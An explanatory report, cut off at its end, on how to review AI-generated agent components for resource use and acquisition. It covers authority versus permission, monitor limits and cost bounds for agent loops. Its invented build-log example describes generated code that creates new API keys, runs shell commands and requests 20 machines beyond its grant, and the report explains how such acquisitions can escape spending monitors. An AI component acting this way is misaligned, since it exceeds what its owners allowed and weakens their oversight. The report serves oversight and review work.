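# Resource consumption and resource acquisition in automatically generated agent components

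## What is a generated agent component, and what does inspecting it involve?

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to choose what to do next. The model writes an action, ordinary program code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the task ends. An action can be anything the surrounding code supports, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command.

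*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's trained parameters and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold is everything around the model: prompts, memory, external tools and the interfaces for calling them, and control logic such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints. The model alone keeps nothing between calls. The scaffold gives the agent its persistence and its ability to interact with the outside world.

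An agent component is a part of an agent that can be reviewed separately, together with its configuration. It may be a tool, a skill, a workflow, a server that offers tools to agents, or a sub-agent, which is a second agent that the first one starts and gives part of the task. A generated component is one that an AI system wrote. Before it runs, someone has to judge how much of the resources it has it will use, and whether it can obtain more.

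Much of the recent data on components concerns skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of metadata (the frontmatter) and continues as free text. Folders for scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF forms, the agent sees only the skill's name and description at start-up. If the task involves a form, the model loads SKILL.md and then a separate file on form-filling. It can also run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields, without ever reading the script's code.

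### How one AI system writes parts of another

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) treated the design of agents as a search problem. Such a search needs a space of possible agents, an algorithm to explore it, and a function to score each candidate. Here the space was Python code. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 received a framework of under 100 lines and had to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. In each round, the meta agent read an archive of earlier designs, described a new idea, implemented it and twice reviewed its own work for novelty. The new agent then ran on validation questions. If it crashed, the meta agent could try up to five times to repair it. The design and its score were then added to the archive.

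The models in that experiment are long out of date, but *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists several later systems that follow the same pattern of sampling, evaluating and iterating. For a reviewer, the scoring function is the part to look at. Hu and colleagues note that it could cover cost, latency or safety, but in their experiments it measured task performance. Scoring of that kind doesn't penalize a design that is wasteful or acquires more than it needs, as long as its answers are correct.

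Their meta agent stayed the same while it produced other agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had a coding agent edit its own codebase, so that each edited copy became a new agent. The first agent had two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files. Over 80 rounds, agents from a growing archive analysed their own evaluation logs, proposed a feature and built it into themselves. These features included an editing tool that replaces a string instead of a whole file, and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has a second model pick the best. The success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%, again with models that newer ones have surpassed.

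*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, in which the procedure that proposes improvements can itself be edited. Agents in this system wrote themselves persistent memory and a way of tracking their own performance. The underlying model, the evaluation and the procedure for choosing which agents to build on were still fixed in the main experiments, and the paper does not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

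Skills are the more everyday kind of generated component. Anthropic advises users to have Claude turn its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Research systems already do this. In *EvoSkill* (2026), one agent proposes a skill and another writes it after reading a skill about how to write skills. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory system that generates new analysis code when no existing skill can handle a measurement. The generator is limited to a fixed number of tool calls, and the skill enters the library only if its code passes a trial run on that measurement. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) similarly creates, evaluates and registers skills, and runs each one in its own isolated environment.

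A trial run of this kind is good evidence that the code does its job on the data at hand, but weak evidence about anything else the code might do. A generated component may not even be useful. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent session wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. Across three configurations, agents using these skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with no skill, while curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Newer models may well do better.

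### Why the output needs inspection

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier counts of agent skills. One marketplace grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later, and by March 2026 there were 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub. These totals don't separate skills written by people from those written by models, but they show how fast the amount of material that somebody might want to check is growing.

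Evidence on how reviewers cope comes mostly from ordinary software, where they review pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company as the share of pull requests labelled AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review overtook human review in coverage, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. However, reverts would not reveal a component that holds a credential it doesn't need, because engineers revert changes that break something and the extra credential breaks nothing.

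In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 GitHub pull requests by AI agents, and 59% of the reviewed ones had only AI reviewers. The lack of review mostly isn't specific to agents' work. In repositories with both human and agent authors, agents' changes received a review slightly more often than human ones (71% against 65%), and by their counts a person took part in about 30% of cases either way. However, people reviewed without AI help in about 6% of the agents' pull requests and 17% of the human ones, and about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent. Reviewing AI-generated code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on such code.

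A reviewer can ask a colleague what a puzzling line of code is for, but may have nobody to ask about a line in a generated component. The person who submitted the component may know no more than the reviewer, and a new session of the model has no record of why an earlier session wrote the line unless someone kept the logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps because it preserves the lineage of every change. Zhang and colleagues still warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to follow. Hu and colleagues were more hopeful because program code is often readable. Both can be right, since code that is clear line by line can be very hard to explain as a whole.

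A scanner that reads only Python would find nothing to examine in most skills, because most contain only instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that only 11.5% of 31,132 skills bundle scripts. The proportion varies widely between collections, however, and in the library that *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes, 105 of 163 skills ship files in a scripts folder.

Once an agent loads a skill, its text becomes part of the agent's working context and can influence its planning, its use of tools and its decision to stop (*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, 2026). *SkillGuard* (2026) found that 62% of 1,260 skills named at least one resource that its framework treats as protected, including hosted services, tools and sub-agents. Readers have no fixed structure to help them find such passages, because the format leaves the body of SKILL.md entirely to its author. Hong (2026), who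 notes this in *From Anatomy to Smells*, also found that over 99% of files break at least one authoring guideline. Another difficulty is that a sentence in the instructions can lead the agent to run a script, which can fetch more code from the network, and one approval at installation covers the whole chain from then on (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

Configuration is the easiest part to skip. A skill's frontmatter may list tools that the agent can use without asking the user. In at least one major agent, this list removes confirmation prompts but does not restrict which tools the agent can use. Of the 6,061 skills whose frontmatter Pandey and colleagues could parse, 770 declared tools, and 457 of those declarations understated what the skill could do.

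One inspection is not enough, because components change. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced 750,898 commits (recorded changes) to 84,200 skills on GitHub. They included only skills with more than three commits, so the average of about nine commits per skill overstates how often a typical skill changes. When authors changed a skill for security reasons, the risk reported by scanners fell in only a small fraction of cases.

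### The tools of inspection

Static analysis means examining code without running it. The simplest form searches for suspicious patterns, such as a password in plain text. More elaborate forms build a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. An analyst can use it to check whether any path leads from the component's entry point to a particular function, such as the one that starts a new process. A call graph usually includes some calls that never happen in practice, and it can miss calls whose target is determined only while the program runs.

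Other methods involve observing the code as it runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment, typically with its own file system and restricted network access, where a component can run with little risk to anything outside. Runtime monitoring records what the component does in a sandbox or in real use, including the processes it starts, the files it touches, the connections it opens, and the money it spends. Monitoring covers only the code paths taken during that run.

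Any of these methods can err in two ways. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, and a false negative is a real problem that raises no alarm. When problems are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components are bad, and a check catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the good ones. It raises about 60 alarms, about 50 of which are false.

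A language model or a person must then read the results. A language model can read code, prose and configuration together, quickly and at low cost, but its verdict may change between readings, and its accuracy is a separate question. A person is slower, but can find out what the component is for and take responsibility for the decision.

Pandey and colleagues used nearly all of this on 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. One model read every file in each skill, and fixed rules checked for items such as embedded secrets. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox that recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic. A second model, from a different company, judged the recordings for most of these skills, and people checked samples. The static reading found evidence that half the skills could reach a shell, the command line through which a program can start almost any other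 program. The sandbox recorded shell use for 518 skills, about one in twelve.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because one session exercises few of the paths through a skill. But the lower figure is less certain than it looks. In a smaller group that also had a control run, shell use appeared in the control every time, so the recording could not separate what the skill did from what the agent does anyway. Repeat scans of 89 skills gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Readers went through 140 skills with a benign verdict in full and found no missed threat, which is reassuring about malice but provides little evidence about reach. Four of the five authors work at companies, and the prompts and scoring rubric are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement exactly.

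### The resources in question

The ordinary computing resources a component uses include processor time, which is the time a processor spends on the component's instructions, and memory, which is the working storage a program occupies while it runs. A process is a running program with its own share of memory, and one process can start others.

Using a language model consumes model tokens, the units of text (often a short word or a piece of a longer one) by which providers measure and bill use. Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests or model tokens a customer may send in a given period.

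A credential is a secret that gives access, such as a password, private key, access token or API key. An access token proves to a service that its holder may act, and an API key is a string of characters that a program uses to identify itself to a service. A cloud machine is a computer, usually a virtual one, that a customer rents over the internet from a cloud company. A cloud role is a named set of permissions within that company's service that a person or program can take on.

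### An invented example: the build-log component

A software team uses an automated build that compiles and tests its code and writes a log of each run. The team asks a coding agent to write a component that reads the logs of failed builds each night, summarises them with a language model and files tickets in the team's issue tracker.

The component's grant, meaning what the team has allowed it, consists of:

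- read access to the build logs
- one API key for the language model
- permission to post tickets
- a budget of 5 dollars a night

The coding agent delivers a component that reads the logs, writes the summaries and files the tickets. The generated code also does the following:

- it retries calls that fail
- it starts sub-agents
- it runs a shell command
- it creates a new API key when authentication fails

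The code comes with a deployment file, the configuration a cloud provider uses to set up and run the component. The file allows up to 20 machines.

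## What separates consuming a resource from acquiring one?

When a call fails, the build-log component repeats it and uses a little more of its 5 dollars. When authentication fails, it creates a new API key, which may cost nothing. The repeated calls are over by morning, but the key may still work next month for anyone who has a copy.

One way to distinguish consumption from acquisition is to describe a component's position at any moment as a pair (b, A). The remaining budget, b, is a list of amounts such as dollars, model tokens and calls per minute. The component's authority, A, is the set of things it can bring about. A step that only uses an amount c is consumption, and changes the position from (b, A) to (b − c, A). A step is an acquisition if it adds something to A, raises the ceiling on b, or creates something usable that outlasts the task. The ceiling is the limit itself, not the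 amount left under it, so the number of calls left can rise when a rate limit refills each minute without any acquisition.

This is a working definition for sorting cases in a review, not an established standard. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes a formal contract for each agent that includes a list R of resource limits, such as 100,000 model tokens, 50 API calls and 5 dollars of outside costs, and a set S of skills the agent may use. The agent keeps to R as long as its use of each resource stays within the limit for that resource. S contains no amounts, so a reviewer checks whether each skill the agent uses is in the set rather than adding up totals.

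An acquisition isn't necessarily wrong. A team may well want its component to create a key. Whether the task needed the key is a separate question that matters for judging power-seeking. In the literature on resource leaks, to "acquire" a resource means only to open a handle, such as a file or a connection, that the code must later release. Most of those acquisitions count as consumption in this report, because the program takes one item from a limited stock and can give it back.

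### Permission and authority

Acquisition is harder to identify than consumption because a list of permissions doesn't reveal all of it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines permissions as the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. For example, suppose Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having the permission. His authority depends on how the permissions are arranged and on what Alice does with hers.

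Alan Karp gave another example in the mailing-list discussion that followed Nicol's *Permity* (2026). Only an administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, but every visitor sees its contents because the server sends them on request. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file was a safe place for secrets.

The build-log component has permission to post tickets. Suppose another program at the company deploys new code whenever a ticket carries a certain label. Then the component has the authority to deploy code, although nobody put that on its list. Posting such a ticket would not be an acquisition, because the component had that authority from the start. A reviewer who looked only for acquisitions would miss it, so A needs checking before the run as well as during it.

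*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) defines a program's authority as the set of effects it could cause. Read literally, this leaves nothing to acquire, because a component that can create a key could already cause everything the key makes possible. A therefore has to mean current authority, which is what the component can bring about while everyone's permissions stay as they are. Eventual authority is what it could bring about after permissions change. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between the two in its proposed formal definitions. A reviewer reading code before it runs mostly wants to know the eventual authority, whereas a monitor tracks the current authority as it changes step by step.

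A is usually impossible to compute exactly, but it can be bounded from both sides. In the discussion of Nicol's post, Miller held that permission never exceeds authority, which would make the list of permissions a lower bound. Matt Rice objected that some systems give out permissions for things their holder has no way to reach, though for a reviewer this error is on the safe side. An upper bound comes from assuming that every program within reach is hostile and following the permissions wherever they lead. Miller and Shapiro note that this method gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing what the programs in between do can turn some of the maybes into noes.

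The same job can also require very different amounts of authority. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy one file to another. The command cp receives two file names as text, so it needs the user's right to open any file the user might name. The command cat, with its input and output redirected, receives two files that the shell has already opened. It also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them. A component that is given opened files has much less authority to misuse than one that is given the right to open files.

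### Four tests for doubtful cases

Many operations are hard to place at first sight, and four questions help.

Acquiring a resource means raising the limit on how much can be used, so the distinction depends on which limit counts. Linux, for example, gives each process a soft limit and a hard limit on a resource. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, the system enforces the soft limit, but an ordinary process may raise its own soft limit as far as the hard one. A process that does this is using room it already had. Only a privileged process can raise the hard limit, and doing so is an acquisition.

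A component acquires a resource when it obtains something that outlasts the task and that someone can spend or act with. Keys, accounts, running machines and scheduled jobs all count. A ticket doesn't, because nobody can spend it or act with it, even though it outlasts the task that produced it.

The difference between consuming a resource and acquiring one is who holds it. The team can see a new machine in its own cloud account and shut it down, but it may not even know about a machine in an account that only the component can log in to.

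When a component shares its budget with a sub-agent, it has less left for itself, but sharing a credential makes a copy of it. A component that gives a sub-agent 2 of its 5 dollars has 3 left. If it gives the sub-agent its API key, it still has the key. The number of holders of a credential can therefore grow without anything running out.

An operation counts as an acquisition if it raises a ceiling or produces something usable that persists. The answers about holding and passing on mostly show how hard the acquisition would be to undo, but they can settle a case when it is unclear whether the component or the team has gained something. The table applies the tests to ten operations, including autoscaling, in which software adds machines as the load grows and removes them as it falls.

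| Operation | Does the ceiling move? | Does it persist? | Who holds it? | Can it be passed on? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | No | No | Nobody | No | Consumption |
| Opening a file within the grant | No | Until the process closes it or ends | The process | Yes, to processes it starts | Consumption |
| Starting a process under a process limit | No | It may outlive the process that started it | The user account it runs under | Not usually | Consumption if it ends with the task |
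| Splitting a budget among sub-agents | No, if the shares add up to no more than the whole | Until the sub-agents finish | The sub-agents | Yes, by dividing it again | Consumption |
| Refreshing an access token | No, if the scope stays the same or narrows | Until the new token expires | The component | Yes, by copying | Consumption unless the scope widens |
| Creating an API key | Sometimes | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Anyone with a copy | Yes, by copying | Acquisition |
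| Asking for a higher rate limit | Only if the provider agrees | Usually | The account | Shared by everything that uses the account | Acquisition once the provider agrees |
| Autoscaling within an approved quota | No | Until the machines shut down | The team's cloud account | Other programs may run on the machines | Consumption if the machines shut down |
| Opening a cloud account | Yes, it has limits of its own | Until someone closes it | Whoever controls the login | Yes | Acquisition |
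| Buying credits | Yes | Until they run out or expire | The account | Shared by everything that uses the account | Acquisition |

A component can do damage by consuming a resource even if it acquires nothing. The process limit described in GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* applies to the total number of processes under the same user ID, and once that total reaches the limit, an attempt to start another fails. A component that starts too many processes can therefore prevent the user's other programs from starting new ones.

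The row on access tokens concerns OAuth, a protocol that services use to issue access tokens to programs. A program may also get a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior* (2024), a message to the OAuth working group, quotes the standard definition, under which the additional access tokens have "identical or narrower scope". Refreshing is mostly harmless, but Parecki (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope*, a draft for a standard, describes refresh tokens that carry broader authorisation than the first access token. For example, a program with one of these could start with read access and later obtain write access without asking the user again. This acquisition is authorised, because the user approved the wider scope at the outset, but a reviewer who looked only at the first access token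 would underestimate what the component could access.

Creating an API key is an acquisition even when it doesn't raise the usage limit. For example, OpenAI sets rate limits for each organisation and each project within it, according to its *Rate limits*, so a second key in the same project should not allow more calls per minute. But the new key persists and anyone can copy it, so revoking the original key no longer cuts off the component's access.

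### How a quota changes the answer

Several answers in the table depend on what the team has granted. Starting a cloud machine is normally an acquisition because the component gains control of another computer. But if the grant includes a quota of 20 machines, b includes the number of machines left in the quota. Starting one reduces that number from 20 to 19 and leaves A unchanged, because A already included running machines in that account.

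Starting machines under a quota counts as consumption only if the component cannot raise the quota and each machine goes back into the stock when the task ends. A machine that keeps running afterwards has been acquired, whatever the quota was, because it remains usable after the task. It also matters who set the quota. The build-log component arrived with a deployment file that allows 20 machines, but the coding agent wrote that file and the team's grant doesn't mention machines, so the file is only a request. If somebody approves it without reading it, the 20 machines become part of the grant, and starting them will then look like ordinary consumption.

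The answer can also depend on whether one considers the grant to a single agent or to the whole system. Ye and Tan let an agent divide its budget among sub-agents, provided that all the agents' total use of each resource stays within the system's budget. They call this rule conservation. When a sub-agent finishes early, its unused share returns to a pool that others can draw from. A sub-agent that receives 10,000 extra model tokens from the pool has acquired something relative to its own earlier limit, but the system as a whole has gained nothing. The system's budget is probably the more useful measure for a reviewer of the whole system, as long as something enforces it. Credentials cannot meaningfully be added up, so the corresponding rule for them is that each sub-agent's authority must lie within the authority of the agent that started it.

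Providers' rules can make it hard to separate consuming a resource from acquiring one. OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to a higher usage tier as its spending rises, and a higher tier usually brings higher rate limits. The monthly usage limit is $100 for an organisation that has paid $5 and $200,000 for one that has paid $1,000. OpenAI's *Is API usage subject to any rate limits* ties the upgrade to total credit purchases. Buying credits can therefore increase what an organisation has available to spend and also bring it closer to the next tier. A component that merely spends a lot, on an account that someone keeps topping up, can end up with higher limits that nobody decided to give it.

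An organisation can guard against this by setting its own limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes spend alerts, which only send a notification, from hard spend limits, which can stop requests. Both are separate from the usage limit that OpenAI sets. Anyone with permission to manage the settings can raise a hard limit, so the reviewer has to check whether the component has that permission. If it does, it can raise its own spend limit, much as a Linux process can raise its own soft limit.

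### Can a monitor enforce both limits?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that track a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what would happen after that step, so it can only enforce rules whose violation happens at a definite point in the run. These rules, called safety properties, require that some bad thing never happens. "No program waits forever" is not a safety property, because however long a program has waited, its turn may still come.

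The two limits a team would want to set on a component both have the right form. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the costs of successive steps, B the total budget, Aₜ the component's authority after step t, and G the authority it was granted. The limits are then:

- spend at most B: c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t
- gain nothing outside the grant: Aₜ ⊆ G for every t

A monitor needs to store one running total for each resource to enforce the spending limit, and a set of rights to enforce the limit on authority. In Schneider's example of access control, the monitor stores which user or program has which right to which object. It allows an operation only if the necessary right is in the store, and it allows only someone who controls an object to give out rights to it. A monitor for generated components would also need to check that every new right lies within G.

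In practice, Schneider's monitor works only if it can observe every relevant step, the program cannot tamper with it, and it can stop the program in time. The last requirement is hard to meet for spending because, as Ye and Tan point out, the number of model tokens a call uses is known only after the call finishes. Authority makes the first requirement hard to meet, because such a monitor tracks rights, but a component's authority can also grow when another program starts behaving differently. In that case, the component takes no step that the monitor could refuse.

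Schneider also observes that a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. He is discussing rules that limit how many seconds a program may be kept waiting, but the point also applies to rented machines, because stopping the component that rented a machine doesn't stop the hourly charge. Similarly, "the component deletes its key by midnight" is a safety property, but stopping the component at midnight doesn't delete the key. The monitor has to block the component from creating the key or be able to revoke the key later.

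### Why the two need separate checks

Schneider discusses whether a security policy should separate changes to rights from ordinary uses of them. His formalism allows the distinction, but he sees no value in forcing it, and he acknowledges that others disagree. He may well be right about writing policies, but a reviewer has different reasons for keeping consumption and acquisition separate, even if one kind of monitor can enforce limits on both.

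The first reason is the size of the possible harm. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 model tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. That is a large overrun in percentage terms, but the loss was 16,000 tokens, whose price is easy to look up. The harm from an overrun is bounded like this only if something can stop the spending. Ye and Tan also describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system with no budget limits got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000 without acquiring anything.

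An acquisition can make the meter unreliable. As long as all of a component's use goes through the meter, the reading equals the real use, and B limits both. If the component obtains a key that a different project pays for, its real use is the meter reading plus whatever goes through the new key, and the reading can stay below B indefinitely. A stricter spending limit won't catch the acquisition either, because creating the key costs almost nothing.

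Checking authority doesn't limit consumption either, because a component with very narrow authority can still use up everything it shares with other components. Miller's thesis describes E, a programming language designed to limit what each part of a program can affect, but he promises progress only "up to resource exhaustion". Parts of a program that run in the same process-like unit share its memory, and any of them can use it all up. He considers that unit the smallest one for which resource limits would be practical.

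The remedies differ as well. Stopping the program ends an overrun, but a key or an account remains until somebody finds and removes it, which requires a record that it exists. It therefore seems reasonable to tolerate a small overshoot in consumption but require approval before any acquisition. Schneider's results show that, in principle, handling the two separately does not weaken enforcement, because monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once, and each rule can have its own mechanism.

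### Does money make the distinction empty?

Money can buy machines, accounts, credits and other people's work. One could argue that a component with 5 dollars to spend already has everything 5 dollars can buy, so there is no difference between consuming and acquiring.

This would be true of 5 dollars in cash, but the build-log component has no cash. Its 5 dollars are a limit on what the team will pay for its model calls, and it cannot spend them on anything else. Ye and Tan's contracts show the same separation. A contract can include a dollar amount for outside costs in R while leaving every means of payment out of S. Their example is a data-analysis agent that is not allowed to use payment APIs even where it could technically reach them. The dollar figure is part of b, and the ability to pay a seller of one's choice is part of A.

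The objection is stronger when a component holds a payment card or a funded account. A then includes every purchase the money allows, and a meter that records only the total will show the same $5 for a batch of model calls as for the first payment on a cloud account. The four tests still distinguish the two, since the model calls leave nothing behind, while the account persists, has its own limits, and belongs to whoever has the login. But someone has to apply the tests to each purchase, which is a lot of work if there are many. The team can avoid most of this work by restricting the card to named sellers and products.

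The broader objection that any resource is as good as money holds for model tokens only if A already contains customers and some means of receiving payment. A component could then use its tokens to do paid work for strangers. Without both, a larger token budget only allows more model calls.

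## How far can a component's cost be predicted before it runs?

The build-log component may spend 5 dollars a night on model calls. Before approving it, a reviewer wants to know the most it could spend and what an ordinary night is likely to cost. An upper bound has to hold for every possible run, and a reviewer can sometimes derive one from the code alone. A forecast of ordinary use needs data from earlier runs.

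No method can produce an upper bound on the number of steps for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If a tool could return a number for every program and input, and that number was always high enough for any program that does stop, anyone could decide this by running the program for that many steps, because a program still running after that would never stop.

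A tool can predict bounds on resource use if it is allowed to return no answer in some cases, and static cost analysis aims to build such tools. An analyser is sound if its upper bounds are never too low, but a sound analyser may still return bounds that are far too high, or none at all.

### From loops to a formula

If a program has no loops or recursion, its resource use is at most that of its most demanding path. For a loop, an analyser must first show that it ends, usually by finding a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every round and cannot fall forever, such as the number of items left in a list. The analyser then writes a recurrence, an equation that defines the resource use of the remaining rounds in terms of the resource use with one round fewer, and solves it to get a formula. Ben Wegbreit's *Mechanical Program Analysis* (1975) automated this kind of reasoning for simple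 Lisp programs.

*Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) applies cost analysis to smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Ethereum charges for each instruction a contract runs, using a unit called gas. Whoever calls a contract sets a gas limit beforehand, and a run that exceeds the limit fails. The paper's tool, GASTAP, reads the compiled contract, works out how each block of code changes the sizes of the data, and writes a cost equation for each block. A solver called PUBS then tries to derive a formula from these equations. PUBS came out of earlier work in Madrid on COSTA, a cost analyser for Java bytecode.

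One of their examples is a lottery contract with a function that goes through a list of N entries until it finds the winner. In the worst case, it reads the whole list. If T(i) is the cost of the loop from position i onwards, then

- T(i) = 779 + T(i + 1) while i is less than N
- T(N) = e, a constant for leaving the loop

The ranking function is N − i. Unrolling the recurrence gives T(0) = 779N + e. Including the gas for instructions outside the loop, GASTAP's bound is 1,555 + 779N gas, plus 15 for memory. The standard compiler for these contracts can give only constant bounds, so it returned infinity for this function.

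The bound for the function that pays out the prize revealed a defect in the contract. The bound is 229,380 + 10,893N gas, where N is the number of players, leaving out small terms for the length of two inputs and the gas used for memory, which GASTAP could not express. The function always runs with a limit of 400,000 gas. The bound is 392,775 for 15 players and 403,668 for 16, so with 16 or more players the payout could fail and leave the contract stuck.

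GASTAP failed on another function in the same contract, which counts tickets by repeatedly subtracting the minimum bet from the player's payment. The contract stores the minimum bet at creation, so the value is not in the code that GASTAP reads. If it were zero, the loop would never end. GASTAP found a bound once Albert and colleagues specified that the value was positive. Agent components have the same problem when a limit is in a configuration file, because an analyser that reads only the code cannot use it.

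Albert and colleagues ran GASTAP on 258,541 public smart-contract functions and got a formula for the instruction cost of 91.85% of them. Most of these were easy, since 86.37% of all functions had a constant cost. The analysis timed out after one minute on about 5% of functions, and for 2.74% it showed that the cost was finite but could not give a formula. For only 0.28%, it could not show that every loop ends. These percentages leave out about 19% of the contract files, which the tools could not decompile. Smart contracts are also a favourable case, because Ethereum's safety guidance discourages costs that depend on the size of the data.

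### Paying for later steps in advance

Adding up each step's worst case can give a bound far above the real total, because a step that uses many resources may only be possible after many steps that use few. Amortised analysis, which Robert Tarjan developed in the 1980s, addresses this by setting aside an allowance, called potential, during early steps for use in later ones. At every point in the run, the potential must cover the next step's resource use plus the potential needed afterwards. As *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) explains, the potential at the start is then an upper bound on total resource use.

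Suppose a program joins three lists of log entries, x, y and z. In many functional languages, joining two lists copies every element of the first and reuses the second. If copying one element takes one unit of work, joining x to y takes as many units as x has elements. Joining the result to z copies the elements of x again, along with those of y.

The analysis assigns 2 units of potential to each element of x, 1 unit to each element of y, and none to the elements of z. In the first join, each element of x uses one unit and enters the joined list with one left, while each element of y enters with its original unit. In the second join, each element of the joined list uses its last unit. If x has 100 elements and y has 50, the starting potential is 250 units, which equals the actual resource use of 100 units in the first join and 150 in the second.

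The numbers 2 and 1 can be computed automatically. Let p and q be the units on each element of x and y, and s the units on each element of the joined list. The first join requires p ≥ s + 1 and q ≥ s, and the second requires s ≥ 1. The smallest solution is s = 1, p = 2 and q = 1. Automatic amortised resource analysis attaches such unknowns to the types in a program. According to *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* (Grosen, 2023), finding a bound then takes only ordinary type inference and a solver for linear constraints, even when the bound itself is not linear.

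Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced the method in *Static Prediction of Heap Space Usage for First-Order Functional Programs* (2003) to bound the memory a program needs. Resource Aware ML later extended it to polynomial bounds in several input sizes, and *Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (2016) describes a version for OCaml, a functional language in practical use. *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) notes that Resource Aware ML is Turing-complete. Turing's result therefore applies to it, and the analysis must fail on some of its programs.

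### The cost of an agent's loop

An agent's cost mostly comes from one loop. Each step sends the model the whole context so far, and the reply and any tool output then make the context longer. Suppose the context starts at c tokens and grows by d tokens per step. Step k then sends c + d(k − 1) tokens, and n steps send a total of

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The second term has the same explanation as the lists. The model rereads a token that enters the context after step k in each of the n − k later steps, so the token carries n − k units of potential. For example, a 10,000-token file adds 350,000 input tokens to a 40-step run if it enters after step 5, but only 50,000 if it enters after step 35.

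If the build-log component has c = 3,000, d = 1,500 and n = 40, and the model outputs 500 tokens per step, the growth of 1,500 consists of those 500 tokens and 1,000 tokens of tool output. The total input is 120,000 + 1,170,000 = 1.29 million tokens, and the total output is 20,000. At illustrative prices of 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, a run costs 4.17 dollars, which is within the nightly budget. The table shows how easily a run can exceed that budget.

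| Case | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 1.29 million | 20,000 | 4.17 |
| 80 steps | 4.98 million | 40,000 | 15.54 |
| 40 steps, 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens per step | 1.29 million | 100,000 | 5.37 |
| 40 steps, 4,000 tokens of tool output per step | 3.63 million | 20,000 | 11.19 |
| 40 steps, three attempts at every call | 3.87 million | 60,000 | 12.51 |
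| The same, in each of eight sub-agents | 30.96 million | 480,000 | 100.08 |

Doubling the steps multiplies the cost by about 3.7. Although no single line of the code looks expensive, the worst case with retries and sub-agents is about 100 dollars, 20 times the budget, if the provider bills every failed attempt in full and every sub-agent uses all 40 steps.

A real agent's context doesn't grow by the same amount at each step. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for combining stages of a run. If one stage lengthens the context by g tokens and the next stage makes m calls, the growth adds m × g input tokens to the second stage. Treating each step as a stage, with equal growth, gives the formula above.

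Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect by running eight models four times each on 500 SWE-bench problems. Input made up most of the cost, even though providers charge much less for context they have recently processed and cached. The agent in the study carried its history forward unchanged, so total input grows with the square of the number of steps when the steps are similar in size, although Bai, Huang and colleagues call the growth exponential.

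Caching lowers the bill but doesn't remove the quadratic term. If re-read tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them costs nothing extra, the 40-step run costs about 0.85 dollars and the 80-step run about 2.42. A worst-case bound should probably still use the full price, because cached context can expire during a delay between steps.

### What the code has to fix

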